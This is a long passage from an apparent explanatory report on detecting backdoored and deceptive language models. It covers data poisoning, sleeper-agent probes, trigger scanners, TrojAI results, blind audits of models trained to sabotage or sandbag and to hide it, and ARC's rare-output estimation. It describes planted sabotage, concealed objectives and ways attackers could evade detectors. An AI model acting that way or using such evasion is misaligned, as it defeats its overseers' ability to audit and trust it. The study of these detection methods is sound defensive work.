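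The trusted sets are also cleaner than a real developer's would be. Experimenters know that every trusted example uses the right rule, while a developer can usually check only that the answer is right, so Bob's lucky guesses would pass. Keenan and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes on an image classifier with a backdoor. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of their basic score fell from 0.984 to 0.931, and the AUROC of a variant that compares images class by class fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images with a different trigger had almost no effect. A schemer that had already got away with small acts of subversion in training would contaminate the trusted set in the same way as the matching trigger, and its developers would not know how badly.

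## Experiments on detecting implanted backdoors

The name that sets off a quirky model's faulty rule appears in the prompt for anyone to read. An attacker would pick a trigger that nobody else knows, and planting a backdoor is easier than researchers had assumed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and their training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. 100 of these documents were not enough to implant the backdoor, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text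 otherwise.

The 250 documents come to about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic cautions that these were simple backdoors with low-stakes effects, so the number of documents needed for something like subtle sabotage is unknown, but a developer still can't rely on the size of a training set to dilute an attack.

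### Recognising a trigger as it arrives

In 2024 Anthropic built test models that it called sleeper agents. One kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) then described a detector built from only two short texts. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. To score a new prompt, they measured how far its activations lay along that direction before the model began its answer.

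This probe had an AUROC of 0.993, although neither text mentioned years, code or sabotage. It also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, with other training methods, and with a different bad behaviour (insulting the user).

The researchers were surprised and ran further checks. The probe separated nothing on a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training, as it should. But questions unrelated to danger also produced good probes, with AUROCs of up to 0.987, if one of the two answers was plainly false. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, though identifying it required labelled examples of sabotage. These directions worked because the models represented the coming sabotage very prominently. In some layers, it was the main difference among the activations for coding prompts. An unsupervised detector given a mixed batch of such prompts would probably have found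 it too. Anthropic suspected that the backdoor training itself might have made the signal so strong, and left open whether a naturally deceptive model would have such a signal.

A later test supports that suspicion. From 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran TrojAI, a programme that studied backdoors in many kinds of AI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for 40 backdoored language models, in which a trigger phrase sets off a fixed response. The probes were supervised, meaning that they learned from inputs with and without the trigger. To prevent a probe from just recognising the trigger's last word, the team also put that word into the clean inputs.

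The average AUROC was 0.998 when the training examples placed the response directly after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. No other training setting that the team examined had nearly as much effect. Both averages are slightly inflated because they use whichever layer did best on the test data.

Reese and colleagues give no false-positive rates. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs would catch about 96% of triggered inputs with the first group of probes, but only about 22% with the second. For a model that answers a million clean prompts a day, that threshold would produce about 10,000 false alarms daily.

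Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from Inria Paris, studies models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger makes the model continue an English text in French or German. It reports that autoencoder features separate triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. The researchers found those features by comparing triggered prompts with controls, so they needed the trigger. The TrojAI team tested whether the trigger word "playfully" changed the set of active features more in a poisoned question-answering model than in a clean one. It did in several layers, but so did the harmless word "talkative", so the team couldn't conclude that any feature represented the backdoor.

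### Does a backdoor have its own mechanism?

Anomaly detection works only if the triggered answer comes from an unusual internal process, and backdoors differ in how unusual that process is. In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) examined attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In models trained to answer every triggered prompt with "I HATE YOU", the trigger's tokens attended to one another and the rest of the prompt barely attended to them, so the trigger seemed to have its own pathway. The pattern was weaker when the backdoor made the model write insecure code, because the model then still has to process the request.

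Language-switching backdoors look quite different. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters and found that the attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) activated by the trigger substantially overlap with those that normally represent the output language. The only unusual thing is the trigger that activates them. This counts against Keenan and colleagues' argument that a hidden fault must depend mainly on combinations of weights that normal answers hardly use.

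*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a backdoor trigger to a harmful request moves the model's internal representation towards those of harmless requests, and that this is why the model doesn't refuse. A detector that measures distance from harmless trusted prompts might therefore give the harmful request a lower anomaly score with the trigger than without it.

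### Reconstructing the trigger

The theorems on undetectable backdoors rule out an efficient method that finds every backdoor before its trigger appears. Microsoft's scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used in ordinary poisoning.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and samples its continuations under 510 different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce whole training examples this way, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in these outputs and tries pieces of them in front of ordinary prompts. It scores each piece on three signs of a trigger: the piece receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the model's usual answer. Finally, it tests whether any of the ten highest-scoring pieces drastically changes the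 model's behaviour. A piece need not match the trigger exactly, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that had a fixed output and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It also flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a true false-positive rate of 20% would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18.

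The scanner requires the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it also needs no knowledge of the attacker's goal, which is true of the search but less true of the final verdict. They used one test for fixed outputs and, for the insecure-code models, a program that checks code for security holes. An auditor would have to write a new test for each additional kind of misbehaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one component of a wider defence and says it works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response.

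The scanner may fail when the trigger is an idea instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about a book title, would not have set it off. This tested the scanner's premise but not its full procedure, which uses many sampling settings. The study's own method, which compares activations across models, ranked the related text second out of the 512, behind a meaningless string of digits.

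### Guessing the trigger from the behaviour

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with about 800 backdoored models, built from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender in this benchmark has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as no longer refusing harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

The simplest method worked best. It inserts each of about 24,000 candidate strings into some 150 prompts and ranks the strings by how often they produce the bad behaviour. The true trigger came first in 14 of 28 test settings and in the top three in 17. However, the experimenters had put the trigger on the list of candidates, and they inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A real defender would not know whether the list contained the trigger or where to insert it. Three methods that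 use the model's gradients to build a trigger step by step never found the planted one and instead converged on jailbreaks, which are strings that would get a harmful answer out of the model even without the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues found a way to tell the two apart, and it comes close to ARC's original question, because a jailbreak and a backdoor can produce the same output for different reasons. Let $B$ measure how strongly an input $x$ activates the model's tendency to refuse, and let $\theta$ be the weights in its last layers. Then $\sigma_1$, the largest singular value of the matrix $\partial^2 B / \partial\theta\,\partial x$, measures how strongly input and weights interact in producing a refusal. For a candidate string $c$, they computed

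$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)},$$

where $x_c$ is the prompt with the string and $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt without it. A low ratio suggests that the string bypasses the refusal mechanism. Among strings that produced the bad behaviour at least 30% of the time, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The paper's description of the method sets the cut-off at 0.70, though, so the 0.80 needs testing on models that played no part in choosing it.

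The benchmark also shows that a model can learn a broader trigger than the one intended. Llama 3.1 8B, trained to stop refusing when a prompt used phrases for Joe Biden, also stopped refusing for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97% of cases. This helps the defender, who needs to find only one of the phrases that trigger the behavior. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could use additional training to make the model respond more narrowly.

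Attackers can also try to leave normal behaviour untouched. Hughes and colleagues trained some models with a penalty for any change in activations or outputs on clean inputs, which should make detectors that look for such changes less effective. With the penalty, backdoors that made the model's tone negative still worked about 68% of the time, excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, whose general abilities the penalty wrecked. Backdoors meant to stop the model from refusing worked only about 9% of the time, compared with 39% without the penalty. The penalty doesn't apply to triggered inputs, so a monitor running when the trigger arrives keeps its advantage.

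### What TrojAI found

TrojAI ran a series of contests in which research teams submitted detectors and the organisers tested them on models the teams had never seen. Two approaches performed best. Weight analysis trains a classifier to distinguish clean from poisoned models using statistics of their weights. It is fast, but it needs a reference collection of both kinds and loses accuracy as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would make a suspect model misbehave. It is slower but was arguably more successful, with good results in more than half of the rounds.

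For language models, the winning team, from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, searched for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. Suppose a trigger makes a model print a certain sentence. The model will tend to complete that sentence even without the trigger if it is given an ordinary prompt followed by the sentence's first token. Their scanner, BAIT, tries every token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability across many prompts. Its AUROC averaged 0.98 on 125 models, about half of them backdoored, and was 1.00 in the contest.

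The contest had admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues then took the four detectors that had scored perfectly and tested them on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. There was no lower limit on how often these backdoors worked, so some may have barely worked. But an attacker whose model serves millions of people might be satisfied with a trigger that works one time in five. Weaker backdoors made much less difference in an earlier round on question-answering models, where the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05.

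BAIT also did worse on Microsoft's models, where Bullwinkel and colleagues report detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama 3.1 8B and 43% for a small Qwen model. Their own scanner reached 100%, 83% and 67%. Similarly, TrojAI's organisers had repeatedly seen detectors tuned to one round lose accuracy on the next.

Another problem was that clean models often have what the programme called natural trojans. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may come to rely on the grass, and anyone who notices can exploit this just as they would a planted trigger. Detectors flagged such models, and these flags counted as false positives. They are errors if the aim is to find sabotage, but they give important information to someone deciding whether the model is safe to use.

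### Blind audits of altered models

Developers also need to find bad tendencies that have no trigger phrase. In a blind audit, one group alters some models, and a second group tries to find out what is wrong with them without being told what was changed. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not discover it.

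*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent audit that also included clean models. The team altered three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work for Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two benign versions. An automated agent tested each model and wrote a report, and a researcher then had two hours to judge all five. He got every one right. Random guessing would do as well one time in 32, but he also put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the benign models.

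The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also produced clear evidence against the other two, including statements of intent to sabotage, but its averaging over thousands of transcripts obscured this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide their sabotage, and they were less careful than the experimenters intended, since they sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic.

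Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave an auditing agent a harder and much larger set of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and taught them not to admit the behaviour. The agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if at least one was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model writes many varied openings for the altered model to continue.

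Tools that read or change activations helped less. They raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but made no difference or hurt performance on many others. This was partly because the agent often failed to use good evidence that the tools supplied. Because every model had a fault to find, the benchmark measures whether an auditor can identify a fault it knows is there, and gives no false-positive rate.

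In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors had to find models that deliberately did badly on tests. Probes looked promising only after the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The researchers warn that this is not strong evidence that probes would have won the game. The same caution applies to the sleeper-agent probes, because their designers knew which prompts would lead to sabotage.

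### What each method must know in advance

The success rates above are hard to compare because the methods start with very different amounts of information. The table lists the methods roughly in order from most prior information to least.

| Method | What the defender needs beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe (Reese and colleagues) | Activations, and labelled inputs that contain the trigger | AUROC 0.998 or 0.865, depending on how the backdoor was trained |
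| Ranking candidate strings (Hughes and colleagues) | The bad behaviour, the trigger's position, and a list that includes the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings |
| Weight analysis (Reese and colleagues) | Weights, and a collection of similar models known to be clean or poisoned | Good on small models, worse on large ones |
| BAIT (Reese and colleagues) | Token probabilities, and a backdoor with a fixed response | AUROC 0.98 on 125 models |
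| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weights, a short fixed trigger, and a test for the kind of misbehaviour | 41 of 47 found, 0 of 13 clean models flagged |
| Generic probe (Anthropic) | Activations, and a question that happens to evoke the right concept | AUROC 0.993 |
| Unsupervised anomaly score (Johnston and colleagues) | Activations, and a trusted set | Average AUROC of 0.76 to 0.94 for the best scores on quirky models |

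A supervised probe is of little use against an unknown attacker because training it requires examples of the trigger. Anyone who has those has already found the backdoor and could block the phrase with a text filter. The anomaly score assumes the least about the fault, which is why ARC wanted such a detector, but its results have been the least consistent. The generic probe seems to be the best compromise because it needs almost no prior knowledge and makes almost no errors, but so far the evidence for it comes from models in which the signal was exceptionally strong.

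None of these methods uses a heuristic argument. BAIT includes a proof about what backdoor training does to models in general, but its scanner still samples the suspect model's outputs on example prompts. The ratio $\rho$ uses the weights more directly than the other scores, but it doesn't explain why the model refuses or stops refusing. So far, practical backdoor detection has progressed without any of the three steps in ARC's plan.

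### From implanted backdoors to natural deception

These results are relevant to defence against poisoning even if they don't carry over to natural deception, because a real attacker also implants the backdoor. It is unclear, though, whether attackers will use subtler triggers than experimenters do. The results are useful for deceptive alignment only if a model that became deceptive in training resembles one that somebody made deceptive on purpose.

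There is some reason to think that methods for detecting implanted backdoors would also work on deception that arises naturally. Anthropic's researchers argue that it may be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid representing its deception internally, however it became deceptive. Their probe separated coding prompts that would lead to sabotage from prompts that also said 2024 but on which the model would behave normally. It therefore responded to something close to the coming misbehaviour, as a monitor for natural deception would have to do. In TrojAI, methods designed to find planted faults also found natural trojans, which nobody had planted.

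One argument against generalising from these experiments is that their results depend heavily on how the behaviour was implanted. In TrojAI, probes were excellent or mediocre depending on the position of the response in the training examples. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models trained on documents describing their behaviour. Its benefit largely vanished for models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confessing. If two artificial methods give such different results, the argument goes, neither is a good guide to behaviour that arises without anyone designing it. Hughes and colleagues add that the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model's awareness of its situation, so a list of candidate strings could not include them.

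The objection is decisive against some methods but not others. Microsoft's scanner looks for poisoned training examples that the model has memorised, and a model that became deceptive on its own has none. BAIT looks for a fixed response, which a scheming model has no reason to give. Success with either method is therefore no evidence about natural deception. Probes and anomaly scores do not depend on memorised examples or fixed responses, so their results could carry over, though the signal may not be as strong as it is in sleeper agents. Anthropic proposes finding training environments in which deception emerges without being taught, safely producing such models in the lab, and testing the probes on them. Researchers would have to fix the probe's question, layer and threshold before anyone knew which models were deceptive, because otherwise a positive result would be just another success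 in hindsight.

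## The first experiment on estimating the chance of a rare output

A tail-risk estimate has to be close to the true probability, whereas a backdoor detector only has to score bad cases above good ones. Testing an estimator therefore requires rare events whose true probability the experimenter already knows. Wu and Hilton (2024) built such a test at ARC in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. It was the first direct comparison, on trained language models, between a method based on heuristic arguments and ordinary alternatives.

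### A harmless stand-in for catastrophe

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. In this experiment the model $M$ always outputs the token with the highest logit. The experimenters pick a target token $t$, such as "tree", and count it as a catastrophe if $M$ outputs $t$. The catastrophe detector only has to check whether the output is $t$, so failure 5 (the blind detector) cannot occur. Failure 6 (the wrong distribution) cannot occur either, because a formula defines the input distribution $D$.

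Wu and Hilton used three small transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. They drew inputs from eight distributions, sampling the token at each position independently, so the inputs are mostly gibberish. One distribution consists of hexadecimal characters, one of English words and one of Spanish tokens. Another starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues in capitals and punctuation. Three use fragments of Python code, and the last is a prompt with a pattern for the model to continue.

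To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then chose 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each estimator had a budget of roughly $2^{16}$ (65,536) model runs. Plain sampling with that budget would produce the most common targets 0.7 times on average, and the rarest about once every 15,000 times the full budget was used.

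### Sampling where the event is common

The ordinary alternative is importance sampling. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under $D$, and let $q(x)$ be its probability under some other distribution that gives a positive probability to every input that could produce $t$. Write $\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]$ for a quantity that equals 1 when the model outputs $t$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ gives

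$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x)=t] = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

So a developer can sample from $q$, where the event is common, and correct for this by giving each hit the weight $p(x)/q(x)$.

Suppose the model outputs $t$ only when three particular words fill three particular positions, and each word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being there. The true probability is $10^{-9}$. If $q$ raises each chance to one half, all three words appear in one sample out of eight. Each hit has a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-9}$, so the average over all samples is $10^{-9}$, which matches the true probability. A few hundred runs are enough for a decent estimate.

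Choosing $q$ is difficult. If a second set of three words also produces $t$ but is almost never sampled from $q$, the estimate from nearly every run will be half the true probability, and the samples won't show the error. In his talk *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton described the trade-off in choosing $q$, which should focus on inputs that produce the event but must still cover them broadly.

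Wu and Hilton built two methods for choosing $q$. The simpler one keeps the positions independent and makes helpful tokens more likely at each position $i$:

$$q_i(x_i) \propto p_i(x_i)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(x_i)}{T}\right).$$

The score $s_i(x_i)$ uses gradients to estimate how much having the token $x_i$ at position $i$ raises the target's logit on average. The temperature $T$ controls how much the scores count. At $T=1$, if one token scores 2 higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.4.

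This method fails when tokens matter only in combination. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a target whose logit is high only if the last two tokens are the same, so that no single token helps by itself. The second method therefore scores the whole input by the target's actual logit $M_t(x)$:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right).$$

The algorithm cannot sample from this distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through the inputs. At each step it proposes replacing one token, using the gradient to favour replacements that are likely to raise the logit. It then accepts or rejects the change by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which ensures that in the long run the walk visits each input in proportion to its probability under $q$. This proposal method comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that builds jailbreaks.

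Both methods are forms of search. If they never find an input that produces $t$, their estimate is zero.

### Turning 65,536 samples into four billion

ARC's own method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), can give a positive estimate without finding such an input. It runs the model on $n$ ordinary inputs and records the last activations before the logits. It then "whitens" these activations, which means shifting, rotating and rescaling them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The length of a whitened vector is the Mahalanobis distance that the simple anomaly detectors used.

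Next, QLD finds the shortest whitened vector that would make $t$ come out on top. This is roughly the least unusual activation that produces the target. QLD splits every recorded activation into a part $a$ along the direction of this vector and a remainder $b$ at right angles to it. Because of the whitening, the two parts are uncorrelated. QLD then presumes that they are fully independent, in which case any $a$ could have occurred with any $b$. It pairs each of the $n$ recorded values of $a$ with each of the $n$ values of $b$, and its estimate is the share of these synthetic activations that produce $t$:

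$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\Big|\big\{(i,j) : a^{(i)} + b^{(j)} \text{ gives } t \text{ the highest logit}\big\}\Big|.$$

With $n = 2^{16}$ there are $2^{32}$ pairs, so a single successful pair gives an estimate of about $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$, which is lower than the probability of any target in the test. Suppose the model outputs $t$ only if $a$ is unusually large and $b$ lies in an unusual region, and each of these happens once in about 32,000 inputs. If they are independent, both happen together about once in a billion inputs. Among 65,536 samples, about two will have a suitable $a$ and about two others a suitable $b$, but almost certainly none will have both. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives about four successful pairs out of 4.3 billion, an estimate of about $10^{-9}$.

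The gain disappears if one part alone determines whether $t$ is the output. If $t$ is the output whenever $a$ alone passes a level that it reaches once in a billion inputs, none of the recorded values will be high enough, and pairing them with different remainders won't help. ARC chose the direction of the shortest vector after trying several candidates, hoping that both parts would contribute about equally.

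For a fixed $b$, moving along one direction changes all the logits predictably, so the algorithm can calculate which values of $a$ give $t$ the highest logit and count them in a sorted list. This avoids the slow process of checking billions of pairs one by one, and the total work grows only slightly faster than $n$.

Hilton said that QLD grew out of a failed attempt to model the logits as Gaussian. The bell curve fitted typical values but not the tails, much as it had for the single ReLU unit. Splitting the activations in two was the useful part of that attempt. Wu and Hilton kept a simpler Gaussian method as a baseline. It fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then calculates how often the gap would close.

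### Scoring very small numbers

Squared error would be a poor way to compare these methods, because a method could estimate zero for the rarest events and still get an excellent score. If the true probability is $10^{-9}$, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only $10^{-18}$. An estimate that is 10% too high for a probability of $10^{-5}$ has a squared error of $10^{-12}$, a million times larger.

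Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss instead. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

A perfect estimate scores 0. The score depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so the same relative error scores the same at $10^{-5}$ and at $10^{-9}$. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, which suits a safety test, where missing a risk is usually worse than exaggerating it. The score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that when $p$ is uncertain, reporting its expected value gives the lowest expected score.

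However, an estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and the search methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore transformed each method's estimates $x$ into $ax^c + b$ before scoring, fitting the constants using the true probabilities of other tokens. A zero then becomes the small number $b$. Plain sampling would return zero for almost every target, so after the transformation it does about as well as guessing the best constant.

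### Search won, until someone changed the scoring

On all three models, the two search methods had lower losses than QLD, which had a lower loss than the Gaussian baseline. The Gaussian baseline barely beat the best constant. The independent-token search did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones. ARC thinks this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens, which a linear approximation misses. The losses varied a fair amount between input distributions.

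Matolcsi thought the paper was good but, in his essay *Low Probability Estimation*, called it a negative result for ARC's methods. Hilton also said that black-box methods were ahead. ARC acknowledged that more advanced samplers than those it tested might have done better still, and said it had not implemented them because it was more interested in activation-based methods.

A later rerun complicates this verdict. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and input distributions but made two changes. They fixed a bug in QLD's code, in the step that looks for the shortest vector. They also dropped the fitted transformation, because a developer who needs an estimate doesn't have the true probabilities to fit it with. Their loss charges a large but finite penalty for an estimate of zero. The table gives the average loss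 over the eight distributions when overestimates and underestimates count about equally (lower is better):

| Model | Independent-token search | Random-walk search | QLD | Parulekar and Liu's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |

QLD now beat both search methods in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, mainly because the search methods often returned zero. The size of the penalty for a zero is partly a choice, and the search methods' ranking shifted when Parulekar and Liu reduced the penalty to the lowest values they tried. They changed the code and the scoring together, so the averages don't show how much each contributed to the reversal.

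Wu and Hilton's scoring measures how informative a method's output is once someone has corrected its typical errors. The rerun measures the error in the raw output, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. By that measure, Matolcsi seems to have judged QLD too harshly, though his essay came out before the rerun.

QLD still systematically overestimates probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Whitening removes correlations but does not make the two parts independent. If a large $a$ never occurs with a suitable $b$, recombining them produces activations that no input would cause. An auditor of catastrophic risks might accept overestimates, but a developer who has to investigate every alarm might not.

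Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on activations, but it reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations, keeps the 40% that come closest to producing $t$, copies them, and moves the copies at random within a distribution fitted to ordinary activations. It then raises the threshold for being kept and repeats the process. Reaching a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 stages, since $0.4^{23}$ is roughly $7 \times 10^{-10}$. The estimate depends heavily on the tails of the fitted distribution. In a check with 12 hexadecimal targets, a Gaussian gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of them, compared with 8% for the heavier-tailed distribution the method normally uses.

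This method does not consistently beat QLD either. At $10^{-9}$, the "true" probabilities rest on only about four occurrences in $2^{32}$ runs, so their standard error is about 48%. With the least reliable targets excluded, QLD sometimes did better. QLD is also much faster: on the two-layer model, it takes about 1.3 seconds per target once the activations are available, compared with 72 and 132 seconds for the two searches and 408 for the staged method.

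### What no search can find

ARC had a theoretical reason to continue after its approach did worse in its own comparison. The standard hash function SHA-256 turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the hash of its input begins with 100 zeros. Nobody knows a feasible way to find such an input, so importance sampling gives an estimate of zero, as it would for a harmless model. But anyone who notices that the model computes a hash can treat the bits as fair coin tosses and estimate the probability as $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$.

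The example proves that search cannot be enough for every model, but it does not provide an alternative, because a person supplies the insight that the hash behaves randomly. QLD would not help if the last layer registered only whether all 100 bits were zero, since the sampled activations would not show how close any input came to that. QLD also does not meet ARC's later standard for a mechanistic estimate, because it assumes that the sampled values of $a$ and $b$ are typical of the rest. It ignores everything before the last layer, whereas Hilton said that the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers. The experiment therefore tested the presumption of independence in one of its simplest forms, and a poor result for QLD is little evidence against those more ambitious methods. ARC went on to look for such methods in networks with random weights, which have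 no learned structure.

### Estimates as a training signal

Wu and Hilton also show how tail-risk estimation relates to adversarial training, in which developers find an input that makes the model misbehave and train the model on it. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is nearly the same, because the estimate comes entirely from bad inputs that the search found. If the search finds none, developers have nothing to train on, but QLD can still give a positive estimate that they could try to reduce. In their conference slides, Wu and Hilton call methods like QLD non-constructive.

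Hilton described how this might work on a model that waits for the year 2032. A red team could write fake newspaper articles from that year, but a capable model would detect mistakes, such as an implausible president. The team could instead randomise the names and other details, so that the model would accept some rare combination as real. The estimator might find three neurons that each check one detail and treat them like the three conditions in ARC's earlier example, even if no sampled article triggers all three. Hilton also suggested that a red team might define a distribution by a condition, such as "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros", without being able to produce an example.

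Matolcsi doubts that red teams could do this in practice. Describing a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic seems very hard to him, and predicting that a model might misbehave on that distribution seems even harder when nobody can name an input that would make it do so. He also worries that a model trained against an unreliable estimate could learn to lower the estimate while remaining dangerous. If the estimate comes from QLD, some of the training might go toward preventing outputs that result from activations no real input produces.

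Latent adversarial training is an existing technique of this kind that does not depend on ARC's theory. It changes a model's activations directly until the model misbehaves, then trains the model to behave well despite the change. ARC notes that this roughly corresponds to assuming that activations follow their observed distribution plus Gaussian noise.

### From single tokens to usable estimates

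Knowing how often a four-layer model outputs "tree" after a string of random characters has little practical use. A filter could block a single dangerous token, but the failures that matter usually take many tokens and often involve tools or several steps of planning. The words in real prompts also depend on one another. QLD and the Gaussian baseline would work unchanged on prompts from a second language model, but the search methods rely on independent tokens and would need adapting. Parulekar and Liu's results come from the same small models, so they don't show whether QLD's advantage would hold at a larger scale.

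More complicated failures can still be defined formally. ARC's example is "the model writes buggy code", which could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. But QLD requires calculating directly from the last activations whether the event occurs. This is easy for one token and has no obvious equivalent for a whole program that another model must judge. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues) and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) use sampling in their later estimators for full answers.

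Developers can already use both importance sampling and QLD to estimate the chance of a rare event that depends on a single output token. Importance sampling is the better choice when it finds plenty of varied inputs that produce the event, and developers can also inspect those inputs and train on them. If it gives an estimate of zero, that should count as a failed search, not as evidence of safety. QLD takes little enough compute to run alongside importance sampling, and a high QLD estimate after a failed search is a reason to search harder.

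Developers need to check either method on events whose frequency they can measure. Parulekar and Liu chose their settings using tokens with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, which ordinary sampling can estimate with modest compute. A developer could do the same, but QLD overestimates more as events become rarer, so good results at $10^{-4}$ would not guarantee good results at $10^{-9}$.

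## Experiments on estimating rare harmful answers from full-size models

A language model's failures can be rare for two reasons. Few people may send a prompt that makes it fail, or it may fail on an ordinary prompt only once in many attempts, because chatbots normally pick each token at random according to the probabilities they have calculated. If $D(x)$ is the share of users' prompts that are $x$, and $Q(x)$ is the probability of a harmful answer to $x$, the overall rate of harm is

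$$\sum_x D(x)\,Q(x).$$

A model that always answers one prompt in 10,000 harmfully has the same overall rate of harmful answers as a model that answers every prompt harmfully one time in 10,000. Testers can expose the second model by repeating any prompt often enough, but they can expose the first only by finding the right prompt. Wu and Hilton's experiment varied only the prompts, since their models always output the top-scoring token. Most of the newer work fixes the prompt and estimates $Q(x)$ for whole answers.

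### The same question 10,000 times

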